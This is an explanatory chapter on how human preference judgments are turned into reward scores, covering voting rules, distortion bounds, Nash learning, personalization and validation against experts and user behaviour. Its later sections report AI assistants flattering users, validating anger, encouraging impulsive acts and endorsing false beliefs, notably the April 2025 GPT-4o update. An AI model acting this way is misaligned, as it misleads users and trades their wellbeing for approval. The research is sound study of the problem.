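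Rating forms rarely distinguish between responses a person finds about equal and responses they can't compare. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, people who declared a tie had rated the two responses only 3 or 4 points apart on average, which suggests that they used the button for near-equality. But a person who can't compare two responses still has to set both sliders, so similar ratings may not mean near-equality. Reading patterns may help distinguish the two cases. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that raters who went back and forth between the responses at least twice disagreed with others more often, which the researchers interpret as indecision. Rereading alone was associated with more agreement.

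### When the majority and the average disagree

Suppose many people ask whether they can take ibuprofen, and none of them mentions other medicines. Two answers are both correct for most people, but A includes a warning about blood-pressure tablets, while B leaves it out and is quicker to read. On a scale from 0 to 1, A is worth 0.8 more than B to the 40% who take such tablets, and B is worth 0.1 more than A to the other 60%. If everyone votes for the answer that suits them better, B wins. But averaged over everyone, A is worth 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26 more than B.

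In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi argued for ranking options by people's average utility, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies his argument to reward models. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that society's do too. If society also treats everyone symmetrically and is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, it must rank options by the sum of individual utilities.

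This leaves open how to compare one person's units with another's. If we rescaled each person's scores so that the answer they preferred was worth 1 and the other 0, B would have the higher average, 0.6 to 0.4. The case for A depends on a kidney injury mattering more than a few seconds of reading, and the votes don't record how much each outcome matters.

Votes can partly reveal how strongly people prefer an answer if people choose imperfectly. In a Bradley-Terry model, someone who values one answer *g* more than another picks it with probability σ(*βg*), where σ is the logistic function and a higher *β* means people more reliably choose what is better for them. Suppose 40% of people gain 0.8 from answer A and the other 60% gain 0.1 from answer B. At *β* = 5, the first group picks A 98% of the time, but the second picks B only 62% of the time, so A wins with 62% of all votes. Once *β* exceeds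 about 16, the second group chooses reliably enough for B to win.

### Distortion and the fictitious average user

A developer who pools choices from many people and fits one Bradley-Terry model is treating them as the choices of one person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical user" and ask how much real users can lose when a model is trained to please her. They measure the loss by the ratio

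distortion = (highest average utility that any policy could give) / (average utility of the policy that the method learns)

In the ibuprofen example, a method that always returned B would have a ratio of 0.32 / 0.06, or about 5.3. A method's distortion is the worst ratio it can produce in any population, even with unlimited data.

To see what a pooled fit rewards, we can look at the condition that holds when its loss is smallest. For every response *y*,

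average over *z* of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) = average over *z* of the share of people who prefer *y* to *z*

where *z* runs over the responses that *y* might meet in a comparison. The right-hand side is the response's Borda score, after an eighteenth-century voting rule. The left-hand side rises whenever *r*(*y*) rises. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out this proof for the ideal case where the data are unlimited and each response can receive any score.

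A Borda count can rank another response above the one that a majority prefers to every alternative. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and the developer adds C, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. The 60% prefer A to both, the 40% prefer both to A, and everyone prefers B to C. A's Borda score is 60%, and B's is 70%, the average of 40% against A and 100% against C. If the three pairs appear equally often, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the comparisons ranks B first and predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although only 40% do. Without the paraphrase, A would have come first. Halpern and colleagues consider this a real danger for language models, which readily produce many versions of the same answer.

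They also point out that the Borda count favours responses that many people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. This can be a sensible compromise, but it can also make answers bland. Many developers first take the majority choice among several raters for each pair. The fitted scores then rank responses by how many pairs they win, which is the Copeland rule, and A comes first again.

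Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*β* / 2) × (1 + e^(−*β*)) / (1 − e^(−*β*))

At *β* = 5, this is 2.5 × 1.0067 / 0.9933 ≈ 2.53, so the best possible guarantee is about 39% of the achievable average utility.

The proof uses a population like this one. About 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 97.5% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. With *β* = 5, the two groups' votes cancel out, so every response wins half its comparisons against every other. The special response has an average utility of 0.0247 and the others 0.0098, a ratio of 2.53, but the votes don't distinguish it from the others. With many responses, a method that relies on these votes will almost certainly pick the wrong one. Choices understate strong preferences because probabilities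 level off near 100%. In this population, the minority's preference is 100 times as strong as the majority's but shifts the chance of a vote away from 50% only 39 times as far.

The standard method fits a reward model to pooled judgments, then trains a policy to score highly on it while staying close to the original model. This method's guarantees are weaker than the best possible ones, which Nash learning from human feedback achieves without using a score.

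| Method | Policy can return any response | Policy must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | About *β*/2 (2.53 at *β* = 5) | About *β*/2 |
| Standard training | At least about *β* when *β* is large; at most the square of the best guarantee (6.4 at *β* = 5) | Can grow exponentially with *β* |
| Nash learning | Equal to the best guarantee | Equal to the best guarantee |

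The exponential case requires data in which nearly all comparisons involve a popular response that the original model almost never writes. The scores of two other responses then depend mainly on how each does against the popular one. A tiny group of enthusiasts can raise one's score above the other's, even if the other is worth far more on average. Since training can't make the popular response common, the policy has to produce one of these two, and it produces the worse one.

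A later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the damage to this mismatch. It shows that when the compared responses come from the same distribution as the original model's output, a version of standard training that limits extreme rewards has a distortion of order *β*, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. The paper's plain-language summary adds that the loss stays fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of their own model's responses. All these figures are worst cases, so they don't measure how much users lose in practice.

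The same mathematics applies to leaderboards. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) ranks language models with a pooled Bradley-Terry fit. Gölz and colleagues conclude that its top model could in principle be much less useful to the average user than one it ranks lower. The ranking also depends on which pairs of models Arena compares, and they are concerned that it compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

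### Nash learning: doing without the score

A majority's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. If the three criteria in the first table were three voters, a majority would prefer Q to P, P to R and R to Q. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) simulated random mixes of the six possible rankings of three responses and found a majority cycle in about 6% of the mixes, though real populations needn't resemble random mixes.

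Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback partly to handle such cases. It keeps the probability *p*(*y* beats *y*′) for each pair of responses and never turns these probabilities into separate scores. As Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, define it, training looks for a policy π* that no other policy π beats more often than it loses:

average of *p*(*y* beats *y*′) ≥ 1/2, with *y* drawn from π* and *y*′ from π

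The name comes from game theory. If two players each choose a policy and the winner is the one whose response people prefer, π* is the Nash equilibrium strategy. For P, Q and R, a policy that always returns one response loses to a policy that always returns the response that beats it. The equilibrium policy returns each a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors. In the example with the paraphrase, the equilibrium policy always returns A, whether or not C is present.

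The pairwise probabilities can come from a model that gives each response several numbers instead of one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes such models, in which swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score. With two numbers per response, the score for *a* against *b* could be *a*₁*b*₂ − *a*₂*b*₁. Three responses spaced evenly around a circle would then form a cycle, with each preferred to the next.

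Without a score, a developer can't measure how good a single response is, only how it compares with particular rivals. The developer also can't average scores across prompts or set a threshold below which the system declines to answer. Nash learning doesn't recover the strength of people's preferences either, when votes don't show it. If people nearly always choose what suits them, Nash learning returns the ibuprofen answer without the warning, because 60% prefer it.

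Nash learning's guarantee also assumes that everyone faces the same policy. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two equally common types of user and two responses, each worth 1 to one type and 0 to the other. Any policy that ignores a user's type averages 0.5, while one that uses it can average 1. Their method trains one policy that takes account of which groups a user belongs to, even if the groups overlap, and gives each group the guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

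### Estimating individual tastes from Arena votes

The potential gain from personalizing text depends on how much users' tastes differ. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimated this from 115,396 English-language Arena votes on 105 models, cast in the summer of 2024 and between April and July 2025. Each voter wrote a prompt, saw responses from two anonymous models, and could pick either one, call a tie or declare both bad. About 17% of votes were ties and 15% were "both bad".

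The team modelled a user's utility from a response as

*U* = Σ *βₖxₖ* + model − *w* *L*(*s*) + position + error

The *xₖ* are thirteen style features, such as length, tables, links and emoji. An LLM judge gave each response an accuracy score *s* from 0 to 10, and *L*(*s*) is the utility lost by scoring below 10. The weights *βₖ* and *w* vary by user and prompt.

Rejecting both responses counts as a third option with its own utility, which the team set at 0 for an average prompt. If the two responses have utilities *V*_A and *V*_B before the error, the chance that the user picks A is

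e^*V*_A / (e^*V*_A + e^*V*_B + 1)

An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit has no natural zero, but here a positive utility means that users find a response more attractive than rejecting both. If both responses had a utility of 1, users would reject them 16% of the time. The zero point marks what users will accept, which may differ from what benefits them. It also varies by prompt, and since each prompt received only one vote, the team could estimate this variation only from broad features of the prompts.

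Accuracy had the largest effect on votes, but mostly at the low end of the scale. For a user with average tastes, and with style and model held fixed, a response scored 7 for accuracy beats one scored 3 in 73% of comparisons, but a response with a perfect 10 beats one scored 7 in only 57%. A response one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one wins 60% of the time, so a response scored 7 can make up for its lower accuracy against a 10 by being about three quarters of a standard deviation longer.

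Users varied widely in what they valued. An estimated 16% gave accuracy no weight, while the user at the 75th percentile gave it 1.6 times the average weight. The 16% estimate assumes that nobody prefers inaccurate answers, and errors by the accuracy judge may account for some of the variation. The average user preferred the response with a table added 54% of the time, though 42% of users preferred no table. About 46% disliked emoji, but only 9% preferred shorter responses.

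Fradkin and colleagues then used these estimates to predict how well different methods of choosing a response would do. They collected responses to 4,916 prompts from ten models and simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from the estimated distribution. They compared each method with always returning the response from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model on average.

| How the system chooses | Predicted wins against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
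|---|---|
| Best of ten responses for the average user, given the prompt | 54% |
| One model for each user, given the user's tastes | 55% |
| Best of ten responses, given the prompt and the user's tastes | 65% |
| The same, with tastes learned from 40 comparisons | 60% |
| One model chosen before it writes, given the prompt and tastes learned from 40 choices | 54% |

When the system knew both the prompt and the user, 69% of the gain in utility came from knowing the user. Choosing by prompt and user still won 61% of the time when all ten responses came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so much of the 65% win rate comes from picking a good response out of ten. This requires the developer to generate all ten.

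Telling one model what the user likes may be cheaper than choosing among ten models. On a subset of 100 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro with up to four instructions about the user's tastes won 68% of the time. But links accounted for 42% of the gain in utility over a fresh response without instructions, and a link raises the preference model's score even if the link is broken. If links were worth nothing, the instructions would win 61% of the time and choosing among ten models would win 64%.

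### Why personal data have helped less elsewhere

Studies that try to predict real people's choices have found much smaller gains. In Chen and colleagues' analysis of PRISM, the most useful personal information raised accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's reward into a shared part and a personal part, and fits this model to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a larger preference dataset. On Community Alignment, adding the personal part changed accuracy on new pairs by −0.07 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. It did not help even for people with 250 or more comparisons. For people new to the model, learning from five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

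The method can find personal tastes when they are strong. For invented users with conflicting tastes, a user's own reward predicted their choices 40 percentage points better than another user's reward did. When the team added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method could still have missed weaker tastes, or tastes that the model's representation of the text doesn't capture.

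Fradkin and colleagues calculate what a system could gain if their estimates of users' tastes were right, and they use those same estimates to decide who wins. No real user voted on the chosen responses. Eldagla and colleagues instead test whether a person's past choices predict their later ones.

The two results would be consistent if many of the differences on Arena came from changes in individual people's preferences. Fradkin and colleagues treat every vote as if it came from a new person, so their model can't distinguish a lasting preference for tables from wanting one that afternoon. Both add to the estimated spread of tastes, but only lasting tastes can guide the next response, and the simulation assumes that all of them last. The finding that people reverse a third of their choices after three days gives some reason to doubt this, and Fradkin and colleagues say that following the same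 users for longer would settle it. Until then, the 65% is best read as what personalisation could achieve if tastes were stable.

Most PRISM responses are also only about 50 words long, so they have little room for the tables, links and formatting that Arena users disagree about. The task matters too, because predicting a choice between two given responses leaves less room for personal taste than picking one of ten.

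Some failures may also come from the form in which a model receives personal information. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of responses in which one meets a particular user's criteria and the other avoids them. Without any information about the user, the best reward model picked the right response up to 76% of the time. Adding the user's past questions to the input made reward models less accurate. When a second model first turned those questions into explicit criteria, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level. People also rated the rejected responses somewhat lower for general helpfulness, so the pairs don't completely isolate personal taste. This helps explain how models did so well without information about the user.

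Even an accurate model of someone's tastes can lead to worse answers. The simulated system that had information about both the prompt and the user chose models with an average benchmark score of 63, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the users who give accuracy no weight, the system would not mark an answer down for being false. If the woman with high blood pressure were one of them and liked long replies, her personal score would be higher for the long, warm answer that wrongly told her ibuprofen was safe.

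## Checking the score against what users value

A score can reproduce the judgments in its training data and still rank the three ibuprofen answers wrongly, so a developer needs to check it against evidence from outside that data. A fresh set of human choices is the easiest to collect. Judgments from people who know the subject reflect the user's benefit more closely, as do users' own reports and behaviour, though in a different way. Evidence of how people fared afterwards reflects it most closely, but developers seldom collect it.

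### Agreement with fresh choices

The usual check is pairwise accuracy. The developer collects *N* new choices, each with a winning response *y*_w and a losing response *y*_l, and counts how often the score *s* puts the two in the right order:

accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*s*(*x*, *y*_w) > *s*(*x*, *y*_l)]

The bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't, so random guessing scores 50% on average. Only the order within each prompt matters, so a reward model can get 100% even if the gaps between its scores are far out of proportion to the differences in value. Each pair also counts equally, however much is at stake.

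*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked two reward models in this way before using them to rank 18 language models. The human choices were Arena votes, excluding ties. One reward model is Arena's own, built on a 32-billion-parameter language model and trained on more than five million human choices. The other, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, is smaller and public.

| Type of prompt | Arena's reward model | Public reward model |
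|---|---|---|
| Coding | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The samples are small. With 120 mathematics pairs, the true figure behind the 87.5% could plausibly lie between about 82% and 93%. With 376 everyday pairs, the range around the 74.2% is about 70% to 79%. Arena's model may also do better here than it would on other data, if the choices it was trained on came from the same website. Even so, results differ enough between types of prompt that a single average would mislead someone who wanted to score, say, coding answers.

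Li and colleagues ranked the 18 language models on 500 everyday prompts, once with each of the two reward models, and the rankings correlated at only 0.25. If the public model's mistakes were random, averaging over 500 prompts should have cancelled most of them and produced similar rankings. The low correlation suggests that the two reward models consistently favour different kinds of response. A developer who knows only that a reward model is right 60% of the time can't tell which kind it favours.

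Accuracy on votes also differs from accuracy on a benchmark like Personalized RewardBench, whose designers decided in advance which response is better. People disagree, so no scorer could get every vote right. A perfect score on Personalized RewardBench is possible in principle, although the best reward model got only 76%.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

Suppose a share *m* of all potential raters would choose the more popular response in a pair. A scorer that always picks that response will match a randomly chosen rater with probability *m*, and no scorer can do better. The ceiling on pairwise accuracy is therefore the average of *m* over all the pairs.

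Developers rarely know *m*, but they can measure how often two raters agree. For one pair, the probability of agreement is *m*² + (1 − *m*)², as it was for one person choosing twice. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers agreed about 67% of the time. If every pair were equally contentious, *m* would be 0.79 and the ceiling on accuracy would be 79%. But raters could also agree 67% of the time if they were unanimous about 34% of the pairs and split evenly over the rest. The ceiling would then be 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 67%. An agreement rate of 67% therefore puts the ceiling between 67% and 79%, and narrowing this range requires several raters for each pair.

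A score of 74% on everyday requests could therefore be close to the ceiling or far below it. Since accuracy on a large sample can't exceed the ceiling, the 87.5% on mathematics implies that voters agree with each other fairly well about mathematical answers, perhaps because those answers are more often plainly right or wrong. Averaging several people's choices raises the ceiling, which helps explain why the CoVal scores matched the crowd better than they matched individuals.

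A score that reaches the ceiling predicts what people like these raters will choose. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 raters preferred B, so a scorer that ranked B above A would match 80% of their choices, the best possible result. A scorer that followed the official medical advice would match 20%.

### Agreement with facts and experts

When answers can be checked, a developer can compare correctness with human preference directly. Li and colleagues also ranked their 18 models by correct answers on established tests. This ranking's correlation with the public Arena leaderboards, which are based on human votes, was 0.76 for coding, 0.70 for other expert knowledge and 0.68 for mathematics. Models that are right more often tend to win more votes, but the rankings differ quite a bit. Part of the difference must come from the questions, since the mathematics tests consist largely of competition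 problems and Arena's users ask about other things.

Medicine allows a closer comparison, because the same expert can judge the same answers in both ways. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) used data from a platform where clinicians see two anonymous answers to a clinical question, choose the better one, and mark both on several criteria from −2 to +2. A negative mark means the content is misleading or unsafe. More than 736 clinicians from at least 28 countries made 26,804 choices between answers from 13 language models.

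A model's rank in preference was a poor guide to its safety. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, got a negative mark for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked second, and 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked second to last. But this is weak evidence, as Elhassan and colleagues warn, because the models did not answer the same questions. Only some of them had to interpret images of heart traces, a task on which 89.9% of answers were inaccurate or harmful. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and the rate of harmful answers, but the 12 models in its results table give a correlation of about −0.06, which is practically none.

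The comparisons within pairs are more informative. In about 5,160 of them, the clinician marked both answers on these criteria, so one can check whether the chosen answer also had the better mark.

| The chosen answer's mark | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the other answer's | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise the ties, noting that in 39% to 46% of the choices the preferred answer had no advantage on a given criterion. But when a clinician gave the two answers different marks for harmlessness, the chosen answer had the higher mark 93% of the time. For accuracy, the figure was 97%. Many of the ties may not be a concern either, since a doctor who finds two answers equally safe can reasonably choose the clearer one. The agreement may look better than it is, though, because the same person gave both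 judgments. A clinician who liked an answer may have marked it generously for safety, as happened with Hosking and colleagues' raters.

The team also tested how well different features predicted the choices. A group of "surface" features (length, clarity and completeness) explained slightly more (a pseudo-*R*² of 0.588, where 1 would be perfect prediction) than the marks for accuracy and harmlessness did (0.551). But completeness is hardly superficial in medicine, where an omitted warning can injure someone. All the features together reached only 0.731, so the two groups largely explain the same choices.

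Length is a more convincing cause for concern. Winning answers were longer on average than losing ones, yet clinicians rated 50% of the longer answers negatively for harmlessness, compared with 23% of the shorter ones. A model's preference score correlated with its accuracy at 0.62 among shorter answers and 0.01 among longer ones. Longer answers may have gone with harder cases, but a developer whose model writes long answers has some reason to doubt that winning votes means those answers are accurate.

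The proposed remedy reverses a rater's choice whenever the clinician marked the rejected answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy, then refits the Bradley-Terry model. This changed the order of the models. It leaves ties as they were and can't correct a mistake that the clinician shares with the raters. Expert marks are still opinions formed away from real use, although for the ibuprofen answers they would almost certainly be better than those of the 80 raters.

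### Satisfaction and behaviour

Experts judge answers to problems they don't have themselves. Users can report whether an answer met their need, but most won't fill in a form, so companies try to infer satisfaction from what users do.

*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied this for AI overviews, the generated summaries that search engines show above their ordinary results. The researchers had 31 people do search tasks in a laboratory, and obtained logs of 6,589 searches by about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine. Both groups rated the overviews from 1 to 5.

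In ordinary search, companies treat more than 30 seconds on a page as a sign that the page was useful. Such a visit is ambiguous when an overview appears above the results. The searcher may have opened the page because the overview didn't answer her question, or because it did and made her curious about something related. Not clicking is just as ambiguous. If the woman with high blood pressure reads answer B in an overview and closes the browser, the log looks the same as if she had read answer A.

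Wang and colleagues therefore had a language model interpret each action in context. The model reads the query, the overview and any page the searcher opened, then labels each action as a sign of satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither before predicting a rating. For the search logs, they also trained the model, rewarding it for predicting ratings accurately and for labelling the most influential actions the same way a stronger model had. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual ratings for this method, called STaRS, and for some alternatives.

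| Basis of the prediction | Laboratory | Search logs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the overview is faithful to its sources | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| A fixed rule about time spent on pages | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| An LLM judge that sees only the query and the overview | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Decision trees fitted to behaviour and a quality score | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| STaRS | 0.41 | 0.46 |

Behaviour clearly adds information beyond the text. But even a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings, and the average error on the search logs was 1.08 points on a five-point scale. That is accurate enough to compare two versions of a product over thousands of searches, but not to tell whether a particular searcher was satisfied.

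As the first row shows, whether an overview was faithful to its sources had almost nothing to do with how satisfied searchers were. Unfaithful overviews may have been too rare to affect the result, or searchers may have been unable to recognize them. In the second case, even a perfect predictor of satisfaction would be nearly useless for detecting fabrication.

Return visits are similarly ambiguous, since people come back both when an assistant has solved their problem and when the problem remains. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons do record an opinion, but only from users who click them, and a click may reflect accuracy, tone or the user's relief at getting an answer.

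### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that gave these clicks more influence. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model was markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

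OpenAI explained, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the main reward signal. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

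*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts how OpenAI checked the update before releasing it. Offline evaluations missed the problem. Some human testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but their instructions covered tone and style, not sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give different users different versions, people rated the new version well, and this persuaded the company to launch it. The testers' unease proved more reliable than the favourable ratings. Users themselves complained once the update was out, so their approval of individual responses had been a poor guide to what they thought of a model that flattered them all the time.

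### Flattery and what happens afterwards

Randomly assigning people to more or less flattering assistants can show whether approval and benefit diverge. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments on quarrels. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from an internet forum whose members had judged the person who posted it to be in the wrong. They then read a response that either endorsed that person's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an assistant for eight rounds.

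In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the flattering responses 9% higher. They trusted the flattering assistant more and were more willing to use it again, so a score that counted return visits would have favoured it. They also became more convinced that they were right, by 62% in the first experiment and 25% in the second, and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% in the first and 10% in the second. The journal version, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Science*, has three experiments with 2,405 participants and the same conclusion.

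A score fitted to those quality ratings would favour the responses that made people less willing to apologise. Whether this harmed them is less certain. The experiments recorded participants' intentions straight after reading or talking, not whether they made up with anyone. The forum's verdict gives some reason to think an apology was due in the imagined disputes. The real conflicts had no such verdict, and some of the participants who became surer that they were right may well have been right.

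Naveed and Fain (2026) studied more ordinary tasks in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be gently agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable, while the fourth got no special instructions. To test accuracy, they had a simulated user repeatedly press each version to accept wrong answers. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions, and another 198 each used one to get feedback on emails they had written.

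| Instructions | Correct answers under pressure | Satisfaction compared with the accuracy-first version | Improvement in the emails (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | 0.34 |
| None | 59.6% | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Gently agreeable | 44.7% | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | +0.52 | 0.24 |

People rated their satisfaction with the policy discussions on a five-point scale. They found the accuracy-first version the least satisfying and the least respectful. Making the model more agreeable did not raise these ratings, perhaps because the ordinary model was already quite sycophantic. The final emails, scored by an LLM judge, were about equally good in all four groups after the analysis adjusted for the quality of the first drafts. The confidence intervals rule out differences of more than about 0.2 points from the ordinary model.

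These results do not show that people dislike accuracy, because the instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as its readiness to disagree, and Naveed and Fain can't separate the effects of the two. A policy discussion also has no correct answer, and the accuracy figures come from a different task. The email results could support either side. Approval failed to identify a better assistant for that task, but there may not have been one.

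Both studies involved brief contact. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, a neutral or a challenging assistant, and a fourth group used no assistant. People with the flattering assistant found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and felt better understood. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks.

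People who used the flattering assistant ended up slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is about a fifth of the typical spread between people, and the team had registered this measure as exploratory. The flattered group did not spend less time with others, become less humble about their opinions or feel less understood by the people around them. It is also uncertain whether flattery makes people less fair in a quarrel. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering assistant did not lead people to blame the other person more, or consider that person's view less, than a conversation with a neutral assistant did. Cheng and colleagues instead compared flattery with responses that withheld endorsement or sided with the forum, so some of the effect on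 willingness to apologise may come from the pushback in one group rather than the flattery in the other.

### Thumbs-up for potentially harmful conversations

Participants in experiments may behave differently from people with something at stake. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, using a tool that summarises conversations without showing them to the researchers. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to form false beliefs, adopt the assistant's moral verdicts, or act in ways that didn't reflect their own values. An example of the last is a user who asks the assistant to write every message in a courtship and sends them unchanged. Even the most common kind of severe case, involving false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations.

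The team then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a thumbs-up more often than average. This held across different subjects, so it isn't only because users rate personal conversations kindly. But users chose whether to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, so someone in distress may have been grateful for other parts of it.

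Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts, such as requests to be told what to do, that invited a disempowering reply. They drew 32 responses to each prompt and selected the one the reward model scored highest from larger and larger sets. Disempowering replies became neither much more nor much less common as the sets grew. The reward model didn't reproduce the apparent preference for such replies in users' clicks, but it didn't correct for it either.

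### How much approval should count

Approval has some value, because feeling understood is one of the things people want from a conversation about their troubles. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people value understanding and reassurance much more from friends than from an AI system, though the flattering assistant provided both. When 500 other people tried all three assistants and chose one to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one, mostly because it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice, so both groups seem to have understood what their chosen assistant offered.

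The measured harms are also modest so far. Social satisfaction dropped by 0.19 points, but over the same three weeks people had conversations that they found helpful and that left them feeling better, so it isn't clear that they were worse off overall. Small effects could still matter across hundreds of millions of users, or grow over years, but three weeks of data is too little to tell.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want assistants trained for long-term well-being, and in *Position* they discuss the objection that this would impose somebody's values on the user. An evaluator who overrules a satisfied user has to state the standard by which the user is mistaken. This is easy for the ibuprofen answers, because the standard is medical advice, which the woman would accept if she knew it. For quarrels, Cheng and colleagues' first experiment relied on the opinion of an internet forum.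 Sharma and colleagues try to avoid the difficulty by asking only whether beliefs are accurate and whether judgments and actions fit the user's own values, but a program that reads one conversation can only estimate those values. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that people may want to defer to the assistant.

Anderson and colleagues propose keeping the current kind of training as the default and adding an optional mode in which the assistant challenges users, explains why, and gives way if they insist. This would let users partly set the standard themselves. The mode would not have helped in April 2025, when nobody had asked for a change in either direction, and it would mostly reach people who already want to be challenged.

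There is little reason to let user approval outweigh an independent standard when one exists, as it does for drug interactions. Without such a standard, asking the same user again later is the least presumptuous alternative to relying on their first opinion.

### Judgments made in hindsight

A hindsight judgment is a rating that the user gives after living with the consequences of a conversation. Anderson and colleagues propose voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later, first to evaluate models and then, if the answers prove valid, to train them to favor conversations that lead to less regret. Because such ratings would be scarce, a second model could learn to predict the outcome from the early part of a conversation. An easier substitute is to score each response for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective,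 but researchers would first have to show that those scores predict how users fare.

Sharma and colleagues' data contain something close to a test of the idea. In some conversations, users reported having acted on what Claude told them or wrote for them. Those who returned after sending messages Claude had drafted often regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me", and these conversations had a much lower share of thumbs-up than average. Users had rated conversations with only the potential for this harm favorably, so the difference is what a developer would hope to see from hindsight.

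The result was different when users had adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. The share of thumbs-up stayed above average. Some of these users had ended relationships or moved house because of the belief, and most still held it. People correct a judgment after bad consequences only if they recognise what caused them. The woman who follows answer B and later has kidney trouble may never connect it with the tablets, and would then keep rating the answer highly.

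The three-week study points to another limitation. People kept finding the flattering assistant more helpful from session to session, so asking them again about the assistant would not have revealed that they had become less satisfied with other people. The researchers found this because they asked about more than the assistant and had a neutral group for comparison. Follow-up questions probably have to be about the user's life, and a developer needs to assign users at random to different versions to interpret the replies.

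Random assignment also helps developers avoid overinterpreting changes of mind. In the three-day retest described earlier, people reversed about a third of their choices with no consequences in between. If a third of users changed their verdict after a week, a developer would therefore learn very little about the advice.

Rare harms also increase the number of users a follow-up needs. In the earlier figures, a 10% chance of a harm valued at −100 made ibuprofen worth 9 less to the woman than paracetamol. The average over *n* women who take ibuprofen has a standard error of 30/√*n*, so the developer needs reports from about 45 of them for the gap of 9 to be twice that error. If the chance of harm is 2%, ibuprofen is still worse by 1, but the developer needs reports from nearly 800 women to show it, and they would all have to follow the bad advice first.

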